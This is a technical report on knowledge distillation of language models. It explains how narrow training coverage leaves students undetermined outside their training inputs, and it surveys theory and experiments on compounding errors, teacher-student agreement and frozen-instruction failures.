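# How narrow training coverage makes distilled models generalise worse

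## What distillation is, and two ways a student can be narrow

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers first used it to transfer the abilities of a large model to a smaller, cheaper one. They now also use it to merge several specialist language models into one, and to teach a language model to do unaided what it could at first do only with extra text in its prompt (Song and Zheng, 2026, *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*). In that last case, called self-distillation, the same model is both teacher and student, but only the teacher copy receives the extra information, such as a worked solution.

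Training compares the student with its teacher only on a limited set of inputs, so the student can match the teacher closely in training and still behave quite differently in use.

### Next-token prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The kettle is", a model might give "boiling" a probability of 0.5 and "on" 0.3, and spread the rest over many thousands of other tokens. To generate text, the software picks one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. A complete answer sampled this way is called a rollout, and two rollouts from the same prompt usually differ.

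Here $x$ is the prompt, $y = (y_1, \dots, y_L)$ is an answer of $L$ tokens, and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before position $t$. The pair $s_t = (x, y_{<t})$ is the state at position $t$. In state $s$, the student gives token $a$ the probability $p_S(a \mid s)$, and the teacher gives it $p_T(a \mid s)$. Training adjusts the student's parameters, $\theta$, and keeps the teacher fixed.

States matter because a 2,000-token answer passes through 2,000 of them. If a student makes a mistake at token 40, it writes the rest of the answer from states that a more careful teacher might never reach.

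### Three ways to train the student

In the simplest set-up the teacher writes answers to a list of prompts, and the student then trains on the texts. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), with the teacher as author. If $D$ is the collection of prompts and answers, the loss, which training tries to make small, is

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[-\sum_{t=1}^{L} \log p_S(y_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

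The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}$ stands for the average over pairs from $D$. The loss falls as the student gives more probability to each token the teacher wrote. If the teacher wrote "boiling", training makes "boiling" more likely, but the student can't learn from this one example that "on" was also a good candidate.

A richer set-up keeps the fixed texts but compares the two models' full next-token probabilities at every state. The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which comes in two directions. With $V$ for the vocabulary, they are

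$$\text{forward KL:}\quad \mathrm{KL}(p_T \,\|\, p_S)(s) = \sum_{a \in V} p_T(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{p_T(a \mid s)}{p_S(a \mid s)},$$

$$\text{reverse KL:}\quad \mathrm{KL}(p_S \,\|\, p_T)(s) = \sum_{a \in V} p_S(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{p_S(a \mid s)}{p_T(a \mid s)}.$$

Both are zero when the models agree exactly, and the choice between them can affect how varied the student's answers are. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, give the standard loss for this set-up as the forward KL, averaged over the positions of each text:

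$$L_{\text{KD}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} \mathrm{KL}(p_T \,\|\, p_S)(s_t)\right].$$

When the student trains on the teacher's probabilities, a single pass over "The kettle is" transfers the probabilities of both "boiling" and "on". Fine-tuning on the teacher's texts approaches the same target if the teacher samples many answers to each prompt, but one or two answers per prompt give only a noisy estimate of those probabilities.

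Both set-ups are off-policy, meaning that the student trains on a fixed set of texts that it did not write. In use, it has to continue from its own words, including its mistakes. Song and Zheng cite a result from imitation learning on how such mistakes can compound. If a learner errs at a small rate $\epsilon$ in the states its expert visits, its total error over $T$ steps can, in the worst case, grow in proportion to $\epsilon T^2$, because one error leads to unfamiliar states where the learner makes more errors.

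On-policy distillation changes who writes. The student produces a rollout, and the teacher scores each token of it. In the form that Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II*, use, the loss is

$$L_{\text{OPD}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim X,\; y\sim p_S(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{L} \mathrm{KL}(p_S \,\|\, p_T)(s_t)\right],$$

where $X$ is the set of training prompts and $y\sim p_S(\cdot \mid x)$ means that the student sampled the answer. Agarwal and colleagues allow either direction of KL here.

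Many implementations skip the sum over the vocabulary and use only the token the student wrote, which gets the score $\log p_T(y_t \mid s_t) - \log p_S(y_t \mid s_t)$. Suppose the student gave its token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.05. The score is then $\log 0.1 \approx -2.3$, and the update makes that token less likely. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, illustrates the scoring with a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan. The student treated it as pure arithmetic and got it wrong. The score heavily penalised the tokens that began each wrong line of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from what came before. The score measures agreement with the teacher in a given state, which is not quite the same as correctness.

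The post also compares off-policy distillation to watching a chess grandmaster, whose moves are excellent but made in positions a novice rarely reaches. On-policy distillation is closer to having a coach grade the novice's own moves, though the coach grades only the games the novice plays. All three losses are averages over some set of states, with no term for states outside that set. On-policy training replaces the teacher's continuations with the student's, but the prompts still come from the developer's list.

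Reinforcement learning is the main alternative to distillation, and experiments often use one version of it, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), as the comparison. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and scores each one, for example by checking the final result. It then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Each answer gets a single score, whereas distillation scores every token. If all the answers in a group are right, their scores are equal and the model learns nothing more from that prompt.

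### Coverage and narrowness

Coverage is how much of the range of inputs, intermediate states or valid answers that matter in use also appears in training. It depends on the use, so a thousand algebra problems might cover a homework helper's work rather well but a general assistant's very badly. Raw counts can also mislead, because a thousand near-copies of one problem add little coverage. Fu and colleagues therefore measure coverage of states by the share of clusters represented in a training set.

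Poor training coverage can make a student narrow in two ways. Input narrowness means the student behaves well only on prompts like those in its training. Suppose a shop's email assistant was trained only on refund requests in English, each with a polite three-paragraph reply. When a customer writes in Spanish and wants a one-line answer, the assistant sends three paragraphs of English. Output narrowness means the student has a small range of answers or methods for any one prompt. For example, a model asked ten times to name a new café might suggest "The Daily Grind" nine times.

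A model can have either fault without the other. For example, the email assistant may word every refund letter differently, and the café model may name boats, bands and bakeries as well as it names cafés but have only one name for each kind.

In this report, naive distillation means training the student to match the teacher on whatever prompts are available, with no step to widen coverage or protect the student's existing abilities. The term applies to all three set-ups. Sampling from the student does not make the prompts more varied.

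A student can score well on its training task despite either kind of narrowness. To detect input narrowness, researchers test the student out of distribution (OOD), on inputs outside the range of its training data. These inputs may differ in subject, language, format or instruction, and a student can pass one such test and fail another.

For output narrowness a common measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$ on each independent try, then

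$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Suppose two students answer ten questions. Student A has a 50% chance of solving each one on any try, while student B always solves the same five and never solves the others. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With four tries, A reaches $1 - 0.5^4$, or about 94%, but B stays at 50% because its extra attempts give the same results. Pass@k requires answers that someone can check, so it doesn't help with café names. It also gives a perfect score to a model that finds the same correct solution every time, even though its answers don't vary.

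### From digit recognition to frontier models

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) introduced this sense of the word "distillation" in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, crediting Rich Caruana and collaborators with an earlier version of the idea. They argued that the probabilities a classifier gives to wrong answers carry information. A classifier might give a picture of a BMW a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but a far larger one than of being a carrot, and such ratios show how the model generalises. So they trained the student on all of the teacher's probabilities, after flattening them so that the small ones counted. On handwritten digits, the large network made 67 test errors and a small one made 146, but the small one made 74 when it was also trained to match the large one.

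The paper also reports two early tests of coverage. When the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training images, it still recognised about 87% of the 3s in the test set, and 98.6% after they raised one parameter, its bias towards answering "3". The teacher's probabilities on other digits evidently conveyed most of what a 3 looks like. A student trained on only 7s and 8s did much worse, with 47.3% errors on the test set, or 13.2% after a similar correction. The researchers chose both corrections using the test set, so the corrected figures indicate what the student had learned rather than how well it would have performed unaided.

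Kim and Rush (2016) extended the method to text in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*. They had a large translation model translate its training sentences, kept one high-scoring output for each, and trained a small model on the results. The best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss of quality. They estimated that a single output represented, on average, only 1.3% of the teacher's distribution for German to English. Losing the rest hardly mattered for translation, since one good rendering is usually enough, but it may matter more where people want several different answers.

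Agarwal and colleagues brought on-policy training to language models of up to 800 million parameters, using a teacher of about 3 billion. It improved on the starting student by roughly twice as much as the older methods did. Its lower computing requirements then gave developers a reason to adopt it. Thinking Machines quotes figures from the Qwen3 developers for a student that began at 55.0% on a competition mathematics test. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 67.6% using 17,920 hours of processor time, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% using 1,800 hours.

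By 2026 the method was a regular part of training large models. Fu and colleagues list Qwen3, MiMo, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 as examples. A common recipe is to train separate specialists and then distil them into one student, sending each prompt to the specialist for its subject. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training specialists with SFT and then GRPO, and distilling more than ten of them into the final student. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve teachers, and *Motif 3* (2026) describes seven. NVIDIA rebuilt its post-training around the same method for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026).

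DeepSeek compares teacher and student over the full vocabulary because, it says, scoring only the sampled token often makes training unstable, but Motif's developers score only that token. The Solar report presents the student's concentration on its teachers' high-confidence continuations as a benefit. That may well be right for mathematics or tool use, but the same concentration can also be seen as output narrowness.

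Distillation can also lower some scores. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), some benchmark scores peaked within a few steps of distillation and then declined. In *Branch and Consolidate*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of merging six specialists that had drifted far from the student. The specialists' average advantage over the student was only about 3.6 points. A plain on-policy version, with randomly chosen prompts and no safeguard for existing skills, recovered 30.0% of that advantage, and training on the specialists' own texts recovered even less. The plain version also lowered the student's score on business tasks that require tool use, from 72.90 to 69.26. The full recipe recovered 97.0% of the advantage. It chose prompts that a specialist could solve and the student could not, and used a frozen copy of the starting model as an extra teacher to limit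 drift. But it also changed the student's starting weights and the balance of the loss, so we cannot tell from the comparison how much of the damage came from the choice of prompts.

One student can recognise a digit it never saw in training, while another can lose a skill it already had. We therefore need to know when and how limited coverage harms a student. The mechanism matters in practice because collecting more prompts does not by itself help a student that saw only one answer to each prompt.

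## Why a limited set of training inputs leaves the student undetermined elsewhere

The distillation losses all have one form. Let $P$ be the distribution of inputs in training, where an input to a language model means a state, and let $g_\theta(x) \ge 0$ measure the gap between the teacher and a student with parameters $\theta$ on input $x$. Then

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\left[g_\theta(x)\right].$$

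An input that never occurs under $P$ adds nothing to this average or to its gradient, which sets the direction of each training step. Two students that match the teacher equally well on every training input therefore have the same loss, however much they differ on other inputs. Training changes the student's behaviour on those other inputs only as a side effect, because the same parameters produce all of its outputs. This side effect depends on the student's starting weights and on the learning algorithm, as a model with two weights can illustrate.

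### A teacher with two weights

Suppose the teacher computes $f_T(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1 + x_2$, so its weights are $(2,1)$. The student has the same form with weights $(w_1, w_2)$, and every training input has the form $(a, 0)$. If the loss is half the squared gap, then

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(w_1 a - 2a)^2\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[a^2]\,(w_1 - 2)^2.$$

The loss does not depend on the second weight, so its gradient is $(\mathbb{E}[a^2](w_1-2),\ 0)$. Gradient descent moves the weights in small steps against this gradient, so $w_1$ approaches 2 and $w_2$ stays at its starting value. A student that starts at $(0,0)$ ends at $(2,0)$, and one that starts at $(0,-1)$ ends at $(2,-1)$. Both fit the training data perfectly, but on the input $(1,1)$ the teacher gives 3 and the students give 2 and 1.

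A million more inputs of the form $(a,0)$ would change nothing, but adding the single input $(0,1)$ would be enough to bring $w_2$ to 1. The result also depends on the training algorithm. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Here it would pull $w_2$ to 0 from either start, and both students would then give the same wrong output on $(1,1)$, about 2.

A language-model student usually starts from a pretrained model rather than from zero, so the counterpart of the $-1$ is that model's existing behaviour on inputs outside the training set. Much of that behaviour may be useful, and training can leave it unchanged or damage it.

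### When a few inputs are enough

How much of the teacher a training set determines depends on the directions in which its inputs vary. Phuong and Lampert (2019), in *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, worked this out exactly for linear classifiers with two classes. Their teacher has a non-zero weight vector $w_*$ in $d$ dimensions, and labels an input $x$ with the probability $\sigma(w_*^\top x)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The theorem assumes the following:

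- The $n$ training inputs are independent draws from a distribution that has a density. This rules out, for example, a distribution that puts all its inputs on one line in the plane.
- The student is also a linear classifier, with one weight per dimension, and all its weights start at zero.
- Training minimises the cross-entropy between the teacher's probabilities and the student's. It uses gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps and runs until it converges.

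Then, with probability 1, the student's weights converge to

$$\hat{w} = \begin{cases} w_*, & n \ge d,\\ X(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top w_*, & n < d,\end{cases}$$

where the columns of $X$ are the training inputs. The expression for $n < d$ is the projection of the teacher's weights onto the span of the inputs, that is, the closest point to $w_*$ among all weighted sums of the inputs. The student can't leave that span, because it starts there and every gradient is itself a weighted sum of the inputs.

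The two-weight example violates the density assumption because its inputs all lie on one line, so no number of them determines both weights. For the student that starts at zero, the projection still correctly gives $(2,0)$, the point on that line closest to $(2,1)$. The student that starts at $(0,-1)$ also violates the assumption about the starting weights, and its second weight stays at $-1$.

The theorem is mostly favourable for distillation, because as few as $d$ inputs can transfer the teacher completely, and fewer may transfer most of it. Phuong and Lampert also bounded the chance that student and teacher choose different classes on a new input from the training distribution. If inputs keep some angular distance from the teacher's decision boundary, the bound for $n < d$ training inputs is $\gamma^n$, where $\gamma < 1$ depends on the distribution. With $\gamma = 0.8$ and 20 training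 inputs, it is about 1.2%, even in a thousand dimensions. The bound does not apply to inputs from a different distribution.

They also directly compared students with equal training loss. The students had to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, with 784 pixels per image and 100 training images. They took the solution that gradient descent finds and added random vectors at right angles to all the training images, which leaves the training loss at its minimum. The larger the added vector, the more often the student tended to disagree with its teacher on test images.

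A milder version of the problem arises when the inputs vary only slightly in some direction. *On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues, 2023) gives the formula for linear regression. After training for time $t$, gradient descent has learned a fraction $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$ of the solution along each direction, where $\lambda$ is larger the more the inputs vary in that direction. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 for the first weight of our example and 0.01 for the second. At $t = 5$ the student has learned 99% of the teacher's first weight and 5% of its second. It gives about 2.0 on $(1,1)$, hardly better than a student trained on inputs whose second coordinate never varied. The second weight needs 100 times as much training as the first to reach 99%.

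### Rare inputs and the density ratio

Let $Q$ be the distribution of inputs in use, and let $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ be the probability of $x$ under $P$ and $Q$. As long as every input that can occur in use can also occur in training, the average gap in use is a reweighted average over the training distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[g(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\left[\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,g(x)\right] \le C\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[g(x)], \qquad C = \max_x \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

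The inequality holds because the gap is never negative and no weight exceeds $C$.

Suppose that 99% of the shop assistant's training emails are in English (type A) and 1% are in Spanish (type B), and that its average error on them is 1%. The two types are equally common in use. The ratio is $0.5/0.99$, or about 0.5, for A and $0.5/0.01 = 50$ for B. So $C$ is 50, and the bound allows an error of up to 50% in use.

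The bound is tight when all the error lies in B. The assistant then gets every English email right and every Spanish one wrong, so its error is 1% in training and 50% in use. If it instead made errors at the same rate on both types, its training error would be the same, but its error in use would be only 1%. Testing on 1,000 random emails from the training mix would not help much, because the assistant that fails on all Spanish emails would get only about ten wrong. Scoring each type separately would reveal the problem.

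If type B never appears in training, $C$ is infinite and there is no guarantee. This is the case for the two-weight students on $(1,1)$.

The bound also applies only to the gap between student and teacher, so better coverage can bring the student closer to a teacher that may itself be wrong on the new inputs. Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *Residual-as-Teacher*, study a teacher that learned from one distribution of inputs and a student that has to work on another. The student trains on the inputs it will face, so its coverage is good, but matching the teacher directly copies any systematic bias the teacher has. For one class of regression models, they prove that the error of a student trained this way can stay above a fixed constant however many examples it sees.

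### Errors that compound over a long answer

When a language model is trained off-policy as a student, its inputs also shift as it writes, because in use it has to continue from its own words. The density-ratio bound is almost useless here because the per-token ratios multiply over an answer. If the student is 1% more likely than the teacher to write each token of a 1,000-token answer, the ratio for the whole answer is $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000.

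In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved a more useful bound, which gives the $\epsilon T^2$ growth. Suppose a learner departs from its expert at an average rate $\epsilon$ in the states the expert visits, and the loss at each of $T$ steps is at most 1. The chance that the learner departs at least once is then at most $T\epsilon$. Until it does, it acts exactly as the expert would. Afterwards it may be in unfamiliar states and incur the maximum loss at every remaining step, for at most $T$ steps. So the expected extra loss is at most $T\epsilon \times T = \epsilon T^2$.

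Growth of this kind can actually occur. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, quote an example by Kääriäinen in which the expected number of mistakes is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{t}}{2}.$$

The formula describes a sequence built from two symbols, where one wrong output makes all later outputs wrong until a second slip reverses it. The $t$-th term is the probability that output $t$ is wrong. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the formula gives 4.7 mistakes on average, compared with 0.1 if slips had no effect on later outputs.

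Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation) as a remedy. The learner first imitates the expert's demonstrations. It then attempts the task itself, and the expert supplies the right action for each state the learner reached. Those states and actions join the dataset, the learner retrains on all of it, and the cycle repeats. The benefit depends on how well the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes. Let $\epsilon$ now be the error rate in the states the learner itself visits, and let $u$ be the most that one wrong step can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. The extra cost is then at most $uT\epsilon$. With $u = 3$ and the numbers above, this bound is 0.3. If one mistake can ruin every later step, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is again quadratic in $T$.

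Agarwal and colleagues drew heavily on this work when they designed on-policy distillation. Their method removes the mismatch within an answer, but not any mismatch between the training prompts and the prompts the student receives in use.

A language-model teacher can't always recover from the student's mistakes. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) describes updates made after the student's partial answer already contains an error. These updates move the student closer to the teacher's predictions for the flawed text but don't make it more accurate, and the paper gives evidence that they can reinforce the error. Song and Zheng likewise say the theory leaves open whether a language-model teacher is reliable and whether the student can learn from its guidance.

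More recently, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) narrowed the conditions under which errors compound quadratically. It analysed imitation with the logarithmic loss, which SFT also uses, under the assumption that the learner can represent the expert exactly and uses the same parameters at every step. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, the bound on how far the learner falls short of the expert grows only linearly with $T$, and querying the expert during training can't improve on that without further assumptions. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make imitation worse. A simplified test on language generation gave a similar but less clear-cut result. For experts that choose at random, as a teacher does when it samples tokens, quadratic growth can still be unavoidable unless deviations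 are easy to recover from.

In distillation, the student is often much smaller than the teacher and may be unable to represent it. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) suggests that this mismatch may be a main cause of compounding errors. In its experiments on simulated control tasks of 50 to 450 steps, errors compounded strongly under plain imitation and less under DAgger. Earlier experiments on similar tasks found little compounding when learners could represent their experts.

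A similar mismatch may explain a failure that *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026) describes in language models. The students replace part of the teacher's attention, which looks back over the whole text, with a mechanism that needs less computation and compresses the text into a running summary. After off-policy distillation, they can drift from their teachers over long outputs and start repeating themselves. On-policy training probably matters most for students like these, which differ a lot from their teachers and have to write long answers.

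### How closely students match their teachers

If a shortage of inputs were the only obstacle, a student with the same architecture as its teacher and plenty of varied data should become nearly identical to it. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, mainly on image classifiers. They measured agreement, the share of images on which student and teacher chose the same class. With a very small network and several hundred thousand training images of handwritten characters, the student agreed with its teacher on over 99% of test images, as expected.

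With a larger network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the student did not closely match its teacher. Even after the researchers added 50,000 synthetic images, the two agreed on less than 80% of test images. The extra images had raised that figure, but they also made the training images harder to match, and agreement on those fell to 95%. In a simpler experiment with a smaller network, the student went through the data 5,000 times, at least ten times the usual number, and still matched its teacher on only 83.3% of the training images.

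The student in that experiment could have matched the teacher perfectly by having the same weights. To test whether training could find this solution, Stanton and colleagues started students from blends of the teacher's final weights and random ones. With 37.5% of the teacher in the blend, the student reached nearly 100% agreement with the teacher. With 25% or less, it settled on a worse solution. They concluded that the main obstacle was optimisation rather than a lack of inputs. The underdetermination argument applies only to students that match the teacher on the training inputs, which many of these students did not.

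They also found that a student with the teacher's architecture could be more accurate when it matched the teacher less closely. Nagarajan and colleagues later explained part of this. Across more than 20 image and text classification settings, they found that the student usually deviates by exaggerating the teacher's level of confidence. Where the teacher is unsure, for example, the student is often even less sure. They trace this to the fact that models learn slowly along directions in which the data vary little. The teacher learns only part of the solution along such a direction, and the student then learns only part of what the teacher learned. That can improve accuracy if the direction contains mostly noise.

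Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of training data in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*. When the student had less data than its teacher, closer agreement with the teacher came with larger gains in accuracy. With 10% of the CIFAR-100 training images, a student trained on labels reached 35% accuracy, and distillation added 25 points. With all the images, distillation added only 2 points to a score of 74%. This fits Phuong and Lampert's finding that a teacher's exact outputs can transfer a lot from few examples. However, a tenth of the images can still cover all 100 classes, so the students' data was limited but not necessarily narrow.

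### Behaviour that carries over to unseen images

*What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) provides the best evidence against a pessimistic reading of the underdetermination argument. Ojha, Li and colleagues trained a teacher to recognise digits in greyscale, on coloured backgrounds and on patches of natural photographs, but showed the students only the greyscale digits. Students that learned from the teacher's probabilities did much better on the other two kinds of image than a student that learned from labels alone.

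The researchers also measured how closely each student's decision boundaries overlapped with the teacher's, with 1 being a perfect overlap. On coloured digits, the student trained on labels scored 0.42, the one trained on the teacher's probabilities scored 0.67, and one trained to match the teacher's internal features scored 0.80.

The researchers found the same kind of transfer in ordinary photographs. A teacher trained to ignore changes of colour gave the same answer to an image and its recoloured version 92.5% of the time. Of two students that had seen no recoloured images, the one trained without a teacher did so 71.3% of the time and the distilled one 82.1%. The distilled student's score dropped considerably when the researchers used a teacher without the colour training, so most of the gain came from what the colour-trained teacher had learned.

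This is consistent with the argument about the loss, which leaves behaviour on coloured digits open, so that behaviour can still be good. The teacher's exact outputs also constrain a student much more tightly than labels do, as Ojha and colleagues explain with a linear example. A label requires only that the student's output have the right sign, and many different weights satisfy that. Matching the teacher's numerical output gives one equation per input. With $m$ weights and a constant term, $m + 1$ independent equations determine all the student's parameters, and the student then agrees with the teacher on every input.

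The inputs $(a,0)$ give only one independent equation for two unknown weights. Greyscale digits vary in far more ways, and the strokes that identify them also identify coloured digits. This may also explain why Hinton and colleagues' student could recognise a 3 without training on one.

However, the transfer was far from complete. The student with an overlap of 0.67 on coloured digits had an overlap of 0.93 on the greyscale ones. Transfer was also weaker when teacher and student had very different architectures. Some of what transferred was undesirable. In one test, the teacher classified gender less accurately for faces of one racial group. Distillation made a student whose accuracy had been roughly equal across groups more accurate overall, but improved it less on that group.

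### Imitating ChatGPT

Facts should be harder to transfer in this way because the answer to one factual question rarely determines the answer to another. In the linear picture, each fact would need its own equation.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. One dataset was broad and consisted mostly of conversations people had posted online. Even its most similar prompts shared little wording. The other dataset was narrow, with about 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT generated in the style of Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. The table gives the percentage of Natural Questions that each model answered correctly.

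| Model | No imitation | Broad conversations | Similar factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | – | – |

Training on similar questions closed more than half of the larger model's gap to ChatGPT, while training on broad conversations widened it. Yet human raters judged about 70% of the answers from the best broadly trained model to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. The students had learned ChatGPT's style, including its use of lists. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original model did so 13% of the time and the student with the most imitation data did so 81% of the time, compared with 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself.

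The experiment does not isolate the effect of coverage. The synthetic questions called for the same brief answers as the test, which gives credit only for exact matches, so some of the differences may come from format rather than knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that the conversational style of the broad data hurt the students' scores. They also attribute much of the remaining gap to weaker pretraining, and larger base models did score better. Still, the students improved on the task that their training data supported and not on the others, as one would expect if coverage matters.

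Later results have made the paper's general pessimism about imitation outdated. Its students learned only from ChatGPT's text, without ChatGPT's probabilities or any feedback on their own answers. On-policy distillation supplies both, and it produced the Qwen3 student's large gain in competition mathematics. That result does not show whether such gains extend to tasks that the training prompts leave out, which researchers tested more directly in 2026.

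## Instructions that never vary during training

The prompts for a narrow task often repeat the same instructions word for word, and only the problem changes. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the instructions change after training. In their card game, General Points, a model must combine the values of four playing cards into an expression that equals 24. The training prompts all stated that jacks, queens and kings count as 10, while the test prompts gave them the values 11, 12 and 13. In a second task, the model follows a route through city streets. In training it turned by compass direction, such as "northwest", but in the test it could only turn "left", "right", "slightly left" or "slightly right".

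The researchers started from one briefly fine-tuned Llama model with 11 billion parameters and trained it further with either SFT or reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation for each. The table gives scores under the changed rules, measured as the percentage of hands solved in the card game and the percentage of correct single steps in navigation.

| Task | Before | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
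|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, shown as an image | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, with street images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Picking at random among the six permitted navigation actions (four turns, moving forward and stopping) would get about 17% of the steps right, so a score of 1.3% suggests a systematic error rather than random guessing. In one failure reported by Chu and colleagues, the route description begins "Turn right to face northwest" and the prompt lists the four permitted turns. The model answers with a turn to the northwest, which would have been correct under the old rule. Such answers became more common as SFT continued. Reinforcement learning could not repair a model that SFT had pushed below 1% on the changed rule.

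To test whether their SFT data were to blame, Chu and colleagues trained another model on card games that included wrong attempts and corrections. They saw the same decline and concluded that SFT itself was the cause. But the new data varied only the attempts, while the stated card values, which changed in the test, stayed the same throughout training.

### Why the loss permits this

Split each prompt into instructions $c$ and a puzzle $s$, and let $T(c, s)$ be the right answer. If every training prompt has the same instructions $c_0$, the SFT loss is

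$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[-\log p_S\big(T(c_0, s) \mid c_0, s\big)\right].$$

One student might look up the value of a king in the prompt, while another might count a king as 10 regardless of the prompt. They give the same answers whenever $c = c_0$, so their losses are equal and the training data can't favour either one.

A pretrained model can usually follow instructions to some extent, but Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) found in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* that SFT can quickly destroy this ability. In the earlier two-weight example, by contrast, the weight that the data left undetermined kept its starting value. The pretrained model probably loses the ability because its parameters are shared across instructions. An update that makes "Up" more likely under the old instructions can also make it more likely under new ones, and no training example counteracts this.

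### The fake-environment test

Lin and colleagues used General Points and Sokoban, a grid puzzle in which the player can push boxes onto targets but can't pull them. Their students were two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For General Points, they took 10,000 demonstrations from Chu and colleagues' dataset. For Sokoban, they ran a search program on 6-by-6 grids with a single box to produce 3,981 pairs of a position and the correct next move.

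The Sokoban training prompts always named the moves Up, Down, Left and Right. The test prompts renamed them A to D, 1 to 4, or a mixture of symbols in which, for example, an asterisk meant up and M meant right. In General Points, face cards counted as 10 in training and as 5 or 7 in the test. These changes were meant to leave the puzzles no harder.

Both students learned the trained versions, but their success under new instructions typically rose briefly and then fell almost to zero. To find out why, the researchers first measured how many responses were valid. A Sokoban response is valid if it uses one of the permitted move names, even if the move is bad. A General Points response is valid if it gives the face cards their stated values in a legal formula. The share of valid responses began high and fell rapidly during training, so the students were failing to follow the instructions, whether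 or not they could still solve the puzzles.

An invalid response could be anything, including gibberish, so Lin and colleagues built "fake" environments, which show the student the new instructions but score its answers by the old ones. In the fake version of numbered Sokoban, the prompt defines 1 as up, but only the word "Up" counts as correct.

A simple model shows what the test can reveal. Suppose a student can solve a puzzle with probability $q$, and that, independently, it answers in the terms the prompt states with probability $r$ and otherwise in the terms from training. Its expected success is then

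$$\text{old instructions: } q, \qquad \text{new instructions: } rq, \qquad \text{fake test: } (1-r)\,q.$$

The training loss doesn't depend on $r$, because both kinds of answer are identical under the old instructions. A student merely confused by new instructions would fail both the fake test and the real one. To score well on the fake test, a student must read the puzzle correctly, solve it and then answer as if the instructions had not changed. If it always does so, $r$ is 0 and its score on the fake test equals its score on the trained version.

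The table gives success rates in percent for students trained on answers without reasoning. Under new instructions, the Sokoban scores are for letters, numbers and mixed symbols, in that order, and the General Points scores are for face cards worth 5 and 7.

| Student and task | Instructions in training | Trained version | New instructions | Fake test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Sokoban | fixed | 98 | 0, 0, 0 | 93 |
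| Qwen, Sokoban | varied | 91 | 92, 89, 84 | 0 |
| Llama, Sokoban | fixed | 92 | 0, 0, 0 | 90 |
| Llama, Sokoban | varied | 91 | 89, 91, 85 | 0 |
| Qwen, General Points | fixed | 61 | 23, 25 | 1 |
| Qwen, General Points | varied | 78 | 71, 70 | 0 |
| Llama, General Points | fixed | 71 | 0, 0 | 68 |
| Llama, General Points | varied | 82 | 64, 72 | 0 |

With fixed instructions, three of the four students did almost as well on the fake test as on the trained version. They had kept their skill at the puzzle but stopped using the instructions, which Lin and colleagues call a frozen-prompt effect. The exception was Qwen on General Points, whose real and fake scores add up to only about 25%, far below its 61% on the trained version. It rarely used the old card values, so it must have had a different problem, perhaps weaker arithmetic with the new values.

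For each method, Lin and colleagues reported the saved version of the student with the best average across their tests, excluding the fake test. This makes the scores somewhat optimistic, but it can't explain differences as large as 0% versus 90%.

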